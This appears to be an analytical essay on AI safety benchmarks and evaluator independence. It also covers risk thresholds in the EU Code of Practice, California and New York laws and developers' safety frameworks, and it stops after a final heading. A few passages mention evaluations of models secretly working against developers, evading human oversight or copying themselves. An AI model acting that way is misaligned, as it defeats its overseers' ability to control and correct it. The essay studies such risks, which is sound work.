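Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They took 26 chat models, all old by now, and collected their scores on 12 ability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. Model i's ability score is

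Sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

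ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on safety. Two models differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

With a correlation that high, a developer can expect a better safety score whenever it trains a more able model, even if nobody there has worked on safety. It can then present ordinary product progress as safety progress, which is what Ren and colleagues mean by "safetywashing". Some of their results were:

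| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
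| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top three safety benchmarks tracked ability at least as closely as a typical ability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to ability or to the computing power used in training. More able models did worse on the bottom two, which is almost inevitable for WMDP because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

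A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for someone who asks it about medicines. Ren and colleagues argue only that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. They also had a stake in the subject, since some of them had helped create several of the benchmarks, including WMDP, which they judged favourably, and ETHICS, which they did not.

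A test's scoring rule can matter more than its subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it assigns 70 per cent confidence to its answers. Ren and colleagues scored calibration on the same set of questions in two ways. A direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score, which many researchers also use for calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

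Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people tend to accept work as safety research when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Publicity and grants are material interests, while deference to well-known researchers resembles Kwak's account of status. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often any of these causes operates.

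### Later checks on agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), five researchers with no institutional affiliation repeated this kind of analysis on newer benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Their results confirm that a safety score can track ability, but show that whether it does depends heavily on the scoring rule.

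One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can pick out the unsafe records from a set describing what agents did. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

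F1 also rewards indiscriminate warnings. In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Small samples are another problem. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that passed more of the harmless records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren's sample of 26 models is better, but it included several from the same developers.

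These flaws seem to come more from the field's immaturity than from an industry protecting itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view after classifying 40 benchmarks. It finds that they cover many kinds of risk but use methods that are too alike, with 34 running in simulated environments and 28 scored by fixed rules.

### Weak measurement beyond safety

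If developers' interests explained the poor quality of safety benchmarks, one would expect other AI benchmarks to be better. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models, that is, how well they measure what they are supposed to. Twenty-nine experts reviewed papers published at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

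- 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute
- fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks
- 53 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to
- 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

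Only 8 per cent of these benchmarks concerned alignment, or how well a model follows human intentions and values. Most tested other things, such as reasoning or programming. Developers like high scores on those too, but it is hard to see how leaving out significance tests would favour the industry as a whole. Haste, cost and common habits are more likely reasons for the omission.

A review limited to safety benchmarks gives a stronger hint of a shared outlook. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance, and that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave reasons for the distinction.

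Similar pass rates can also correspond to different rates of harmful answers in real use. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 concerned hate. If the refusal rates held outside the test, the model would give roughly 1 harmful answer about self-harm and 7 hateful answers per 100,000 requests. Self-harm could still be the worse problem, because one answer that encourages suicide may do more damage than seven insults.

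Safety engineers have long combined the likelihood of a harm with its severity, a method that AI benchmark designers could have borrowed. Yu and colleagues think most of them instead extended the benchmarking culture of computer science. This shared outlook didn't necessarily come from developers, since universities have the same culture. Pass-or-fail scoring is also cheap and easy to automate, whereas scoring severity requires somebody to decide how much worse one harm is than another.

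### Private practice on a public leaderboard

Some developers have had better terms than others on Chatbot Arena, a test that began as an academic project. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The test measures which answers people prefer, though Ren and colleagues counted it among the alignment benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and models' ability.

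In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that a few developers could enter many unreleased versions of a model privately and then choose which one to publish. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. In the same period, they counted 10 from Google and none from university laboratories.

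To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

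Private entries also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received 30 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

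LMArena's operators dispute much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they say they show the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer it. According to The Decoder, they try to grant every developer's request for private testing, rank only the released model, and deny that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage.

If Arena's operators score the released model on fresh votes, a lucky score in private testing should not help it. But a developer could still use private testing to find the version that Arena's voters like best. Something similar happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then changed their policies.

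Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies it criticises, and they began it after noticing that Cohere's model appeared less often than others. They disclosed this, and their co-authors included researchers at several universities. The researchers suspect that the problems grew gradually, as the leaderboard's operators made one concession after another to large developers. Such concessions look more like the result of material influence than of a shared outlook, since a leaderboard needs popular models to attract users.

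### Access, money and the right to publish

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators typically get limited access, limited technical information and little time, even with a developer's permission. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes practical obstacles, such as model updates during a test and tight limits on the number of queries. Researchers who probe a model without an agreement can lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

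Some evaluators obtained much better terms in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may explain how the cuts affect the conclusions. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI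 refuses to confirm something, they may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Under these terms, OpenAI would find it hard to suppress a bad result, but readers might have to accept the result without seeing all the evidence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is stricter. It proposes that evaluators publish as much as possible by default and, where feasible, enough for others to repeat the work.

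The right to publish also doesn't widen what an evaluation covers. Apollo will examine four claims, all about whether models might secretly work against their developer. That danger is important, but Apollo's reports will not show whether the same models give worse advice to some groups of users. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", partly to confirm developers' own safety claims. An evaluator hired for that purpose starts from the developer's view of what needs checking.

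Payment can also create a conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments because philanthropic money is unpredictable and insufficient. This would make evaluators less dependent on the company they are testing, but no less dependent on the industry. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to firms that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. These firms have a reason to design tests that their clients do well on, but the paper describes this as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

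The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developers they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that confidentiality clauses giving a developer the right to review a report may delay its release or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

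Conditions on evaluators' finances can't rule out a shared outlook, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Some critics already see such a conflict in evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The open letter asks developers to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which would do more to counter a shared outlook than a ban on shareholdings.

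Governments also have limited resources. Participants in a discussion written up by the UK AI Security Institute noted that evaluators have to set priorities because they are short of money, staff and time. An evaluator with few resources may reuse a developer's test simply because it is already available.

### Omissions that outsiders share

Gaps in benchmark coverage are easier to find than to explain. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

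However, most of the six are tests of knowledge and reasoning, and they weren't designed to detect a model escaping control. METR and Apollo study this behaviour with other methods. The finding shows that a developer can't demonstrate compliance using these benchmarks alone, as Prandi and colleagues also conclude.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. It also found little research on harms in medicine and finance, or on persuasive and addictive features. Companies may prefer not to study the harms of products they are already selling, but outsiders also lack the data to study them.

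If developers and independent evaluators share an outlook, they are likely to leave the same harms out of their evaluations, even where outsiders have the money and data to test for them. The best evidence on this comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the detail in each on seven subjects, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account, and interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

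Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. That comparison flatters the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found their work by searching for evaluations of these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The differences between subjects are more useful:

- **Bias.** Developers' reporting declined, while outsiders studied bias in detail. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said of it, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay."
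- **Environmental costs.** Developers' reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had known how to report these costs, so immature science can't explain the decline. Another interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad".
- **The working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.** Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned them, and outsiders hardly covered them either.

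The results on bias count against a shared outlook, because independent researchers did not copy the developers' omission. Together with the interviews, these results suggest that material interest explains much of what developers leave out. A shared outlook could explain the neglect of working conditions, but outsiders may simply lack information, since they can't easily find out whom a developer employs to label data or what it pays them. The crude treatment of severity reported in Yu's review is more likely to reflect a shared outlook, because anyone who writes a benchmark can grade harms without a developer's permission.

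Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute because these deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. This leaves an important gap in the evidence, since the outsiders who differed from developers did not include those whom developers now invite in.

Researchers could apply the second of the four tests to invited evaluators. The evaluators, a group of university researchers and a group of people from other professions would each rank the harms most worth testing for before seeing a developer's list. Each group would then design tests with the same budget and access. If the invited evaluators ranked harms as developers do and the other groups did not, that would suggest a shared outlook, particularly if good contrary evidence did not change the evaluators' ranking. If all the groups ranked the harms similarly but dropped the same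 ones when they designed the tests, cost or difficulty would be the better explanation.

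## Comparisons of risk definitions and thresholds in official texts and company policies

People can rank harms only if they agree on what counts as a risk. The European Commission and the committee behind a leading AI standard disagreed about that, and anyone can compare their written definitions.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected as a basis for the AI Act's rules on quality management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and notes that the effect can be "positive or negative" (ISO, 2023). A longer version of this definition, in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, adds "on objectives". Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own objectives for AI. The AI Act instead defines risk as the "probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm.

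Suppose the maker of the emergency-call software is considering an update that will probably win new customers but may miss more heart attacks among callers with strong accents. Under ISO's definition, uncertainty about sales and uncertainty about missed heart attacks are both risks, and the missed heart attacks matter to the extent that they affect the company's objectives. Under the AI Act's definition, the missed heart attacks count even if the company loses no customers over them, and disappointing sales don't count.

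The contrast is less stark in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and societies. A company that followed the standard would have to consider the callers, but within a system built around its own aims. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's scientific service, found that international AI standards tended to focus on "protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". It called for standards for the Act to focus on risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

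The official check mattered because many people expected ISO/IEC 42001 to pass. In January 2024, DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) said that the European standards bodies would probably adopt it and that it would become a harmonised standard. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. If the European Commission had accepted the standard, a company could have gained the presumption of conformity by managing risks to its own goals.

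The ISO definition of risk reached AI through a template, and it reflects the outlook of people who write management standards for every industry rather than that of AI developers. ISO gives its management standards the same core definitions, including those on quality and information security, so whoever edited the AI standard would have started with this one. A European railway safety agency lists the same definition.

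The replacement, EN 18286, came from JTC 21, the committee whose membership is in dispute. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), sets explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers risks to the working of the management system and risks arising from the product in separate clauses. An annex covers consulting affected people about their rights, but it is informative, so companies need not follow it. The Commission held the committee to a definition in the law and did not have to replace it to get this text. This suggests that a specific legal mandate can overcome the influence of both industry members and professional habits.

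That remedy depends on the law being specific, and the Act is much less specific about "acceptable" risk than about risk itself. The Joint Research Centre accepted that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy measures or thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to ensure that the provider's choices were demonstrably appropriate. So the officials who objected to the industry's definition of risk still expected companies to set many of their own thresholds.

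### Which texts came first

Developers published thresholds for the most advanced models before governments did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, each developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under a typical threshold, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

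Also in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such thresholds. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

The official texts resemble the company policies in structure and partly in content. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and model autonomy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign it to assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

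The dates show that OpenAI didn't copy the Code, but they don't prove that the Code's list came from OpenAI's. Governments worried about biological weapons long before AI companies existed, and both lists could come from the same research. The lists also diverged: OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked dangers in April 2025, but the Code still included manipulation three months later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, so official texts may by then have been influencing companies.

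Official texts and company policies now borrow wording from each other. METR (2025) published a template that any developer can adapt into a safety framework, based mainly on the Code and partly on METR's own study of what existing company policies had in common. A policy based on the template will look much like the law, partly because the law looked like earlier company policies. In a few years, researchers will find it hard to tell which influenced the other, which is a reason to preserve dated drafts now.

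### Thresholds in the EU's Code of Practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from developers of the most powerful models. The main steps are:

1. The developer defines "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
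2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works.
3. It tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict the model or keep it off the market.

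The developer therefore sets the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. It must also state whether advice from outsiders, including governments, affects its decision to proceed and, if so, how, but it may answer that the advice has no effect.

The developer must give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The developer may not remove anything from the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The AI Office therefore learns much more than a bank supervisor would from a single value-at-risk figure.

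The timing weakens this check. Developers normally have to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market, but if the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later. An interim report with the reasons for going ahead must come without delay. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model first, though the AI Act allows the Commission to overrule the developer afterwards. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

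The Code's glossary gives industry practice some authority over what counts as compliance. Many of the Code's duties require "appropriate" measures, which a developer may meet through "best practice". The European Commission defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If most developers adopted a weak test and sincerely considered it the best available, it would be best practice by definition. The definition gives university researchers and patients' groups no say. Workplace exposure limits had a similar weakness when committees relied on what factories already achieved.

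The Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice to the forefront of research. A university could in principle raise the standard for every developer by publishing a better test, but only if someone at the AI Office noticed the test and insisted on it.

The independent experts who led the drafting doubted that the office had enough people for such work. In a statement published with the final text, they recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and paying more for technical talent. They praised the UK's AI Security Institute, whose recruiters had travelled to California and hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such experts would be better at finding faults in a developer's justification, but they might also share the developer's assumptions about which faults matter. The statement does not suggest recruiting people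 with different training to balance them.

### Thresholds in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous abilities. No official can reject a threshold for being too high, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework or misleading the public about a catastrophic risk.

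The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would have first judged for themselves what was unreasonable, but the attorney general could have disputed their judgement in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

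Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced much of the bill with text similar to California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports, though some of New York's original provisions survived. The developer's own framework replaced the ban on unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main duty on large developers is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, calls the final law "narrower and less punitive" than the June version.

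A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent. The office might use this power to demand more detail about thresholds, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how far it will go.

The three texts divide the decisions as follows:

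| | Who sets the threshold? | Who judges whether a model has reached it? | Who may overrule the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with written reasons | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The Commission, under the AI Act, normally after release |
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which must describe any use of outside assessors | Nobody on the threshold itself; the attorney general can enforce the developer's own framework |
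| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | The developer | The Department of Financial Services can make and enforce rules, but their reach is still unclear |

### Did officials have an alternative?

The Code may resemble company policies simply because nobody else had drafts. Until 2025 no government had published a detailed set of capability thresholds with matching safeguards. The Code's drafters had nine months and needed something that developers could apply to real models. Kris Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that, on standards committees, those who already have a policy can set the frame. This applies to the Code even without lobbying by the companies or admiration for them.

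This explains well why officials describe dangers in terms of a model's abilities, but less well why they let developers decide what is acceptable. Two state legislatures voted for a general legal limit before their governors objected. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition a year later, and it was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

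A shared technical outlook therefore does not explain the American laws as a whole well, because the legislators did not start from the developers' view of who should decide. The governors may have yielded to pressure from an important industry, or been persuaded that "unreasonable" was too vague for a company to follow. Hochul's stated reason fits the second account. Consistency between states is a sensible aim, but it is also what a company operating in both states would want. Her memorandum cannot show which consideration decided the matter.

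The EU's Code is a stronger candidate for a shared outlook. Independent experts led the drafting and developers were a small minority of the participants, yet the Code leaves developers much the same decisions as their own frameworks do. This is the situation the third test describes. But the drafters also added duties that developers had not generally accepted in their own policies, such as sending a regulator unredacted reports. The Act they worked under had also already made developers responsible for assessing their own models.

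### When developers change their own thresholds

A law that requires a company to follow its own policy becomes weaker or stronger whenever the company changes the policy. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires a record of how and why a framework changed and requires the new version to still be state of the art. Neither text forbids a developer from raising a threshold.

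Developers have often revised their frameworks, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes looser. In April 2025, besides dropping persuasion, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons. But days earlier, it had narrowed the kinds of insider theft that safeguards at this level had to withstand.

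The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards, particularly against theft by governments, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that tests had not shown clearly enough whether models were dangerous, which made it harder to persuade others to act. It replaced the commitment with safety goals, regular public reports on risk and recommendations for the whole industry.

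The argument about competitors may be correct, and Anthropic's staff may sincerely believe it. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since a pause would have been very expensive. Sincere belief and commercial interest would both lead to the same decision, so the decision is poor evidence of which one motivated it. It does show that officials gain little by writing a company's promise into law if the company can withdraw the promise first.

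Anthropic still decides whether its models have reached the remaining thresholds. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests used for such judgements would reveal a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

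His agreement carries some weight because he does not work for Anthropic and often criticises it. But he was commenting on a decision the company had already made, and he relied largely on evidence it had chosen to publish. An independent body applying the same threshold to the same model could have reached the same answer. Such a body would have to decide a number of cases before anyone could say whether developers' judgements lean towards release.

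### The choice of baseline

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors depends on what a new model's risk is compared with. The same choice arises in official texts, and it can make a large difference.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1.0 per cent if no AI models existed. It is 1.8 per cent with the models already on the market, and would be 2.0 per cent if a new model joined them. A regulator allows a model to add at most 0.5 percentage points.

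- Compared with a world without AI, the risk would be 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 points higher, so the model fails.
- Compared with a world that has the existing models, the risk would be 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 points higher, so the model passes.

Everyone in this example agrees on the facts and the limit. Even with better estimates, a committee could reverse its decision by changing the baseline.

There is a good argument for comparing the new model with existing ones. The regulator is deciding about a single model, and banning it would prevent only 0.2 points of risk and leave the other 0.8. A developer could fairly object if the regulator refused it permission because of what its competitors had released.

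But if every model gets this treatment, the total added risk has no limit. The existing 0.8 points might have come from two earlier models that each added 0.4 and would each have passed. If three more models add 0.4 points each after the new one, they all pass too, and the yearly risk reaches 3.2 per cent. That is 2.2 points above the level without AI, although no model broke the 0.5-point rule. To prevent this, a regulator could set a limit on the total and make developers share it, as governments do with some kinds of pollution.

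Company policies have tended to compare a model with what already exists, as OpenAI's clause about competitors does. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would not qualify if others already posed the same danger.

The EU's Code contains a limited version of the same idea. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, and then doesn't have to publish a summary of its report or give independent evaluators free access after release. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, even though it never went through the Code's full assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

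The drafters made it hard to climb in steps as large as those in the example. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. A newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment. Still, the oldest references are acceptable partly because they already existed. The Code also exempts developers from its security duties for any model less capable than one the public can already download. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but the exemption widens whenever somebody releases a more capable one for download.

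The choice of baseline would suit the second of the four tests, because which comparison is fair to the people who bear the risk is a question of value. If engineers without industry ties favoured the existing-models baseline as strongly as developers do, and informed people from other professions did not, that would be better evidence of a shared outlook than agreement about how to run a test.

### Numerical limits in other industries

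Regulators in some industries have set limits on risk itself. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt accidental death that people living near a plant already faced. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The goal guides the commission's decisions and is not a legal limit for each plant.

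Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached this figure from the accident record of the time. There had been roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, each one's share is

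10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

This limit was also based on what the industry already achieved, so a numerical rule can still reflect existing practice. But the regulators chose the number and published the arithmetic behind it. A critic who thinks that an aircraft has 1,000 such failures, or that passengers deserve a safety record ten times better, can say exactly where the calculation should change. A developer's description of a dangerous ability is much harder to challenge this precisely.

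Many AI researchers and developers argue that numerical limits on risk would be premature. An aircraft engineer can measure how often a pump fails. If it fails once in 1,000 flights and an independent backup fails equally often, both should fail on about one flight in a million. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which a model might help cause a catastrophe. Terrorists also adapt when a safeguard blocks them, and a fault in a model can defeat several safeguards at once, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would understate the risk. Because of this difficulty, the Code allows developers to describe a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

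If the risk limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and competent experts' estimates for a model range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the limit alone cannot settle whether the model is acceptable. A developer could also commission estimates until one fell below the limit.

Yet a developer that declares a risk acceptable without giving a number faces the same uncertainty. It has still judged the probability, but in a way others can't easily check. With a published limit, the regulator would at least have to say who bears the burden of proof when estimates fall on both sides of it. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe enough before the regulator will certify it.

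Even in aviation, a manufacturer can influence which safety limit applies. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had rated a malfunction of a new flight-control system as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures therefore did not apply. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. A numerical limit for AI would also need care over who classifies the harms and supplies the assumptions.

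Legislators have set some numerical thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model needs the strictest oversight if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York use a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's SB 53 also quantifies severity, defining a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For likelihood, it refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk", so developers have to decide for themselves whether a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million is too high.

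## Evidence on safeguards

When developers set their own thresholds, much depends on who writes the standards they follow and who checks their tests. A safeguard against capture can change who holds these roles, what they stand to gain, or how they think about risk. Few organizations have tried such safeguards on AI standards, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### Paying for seats

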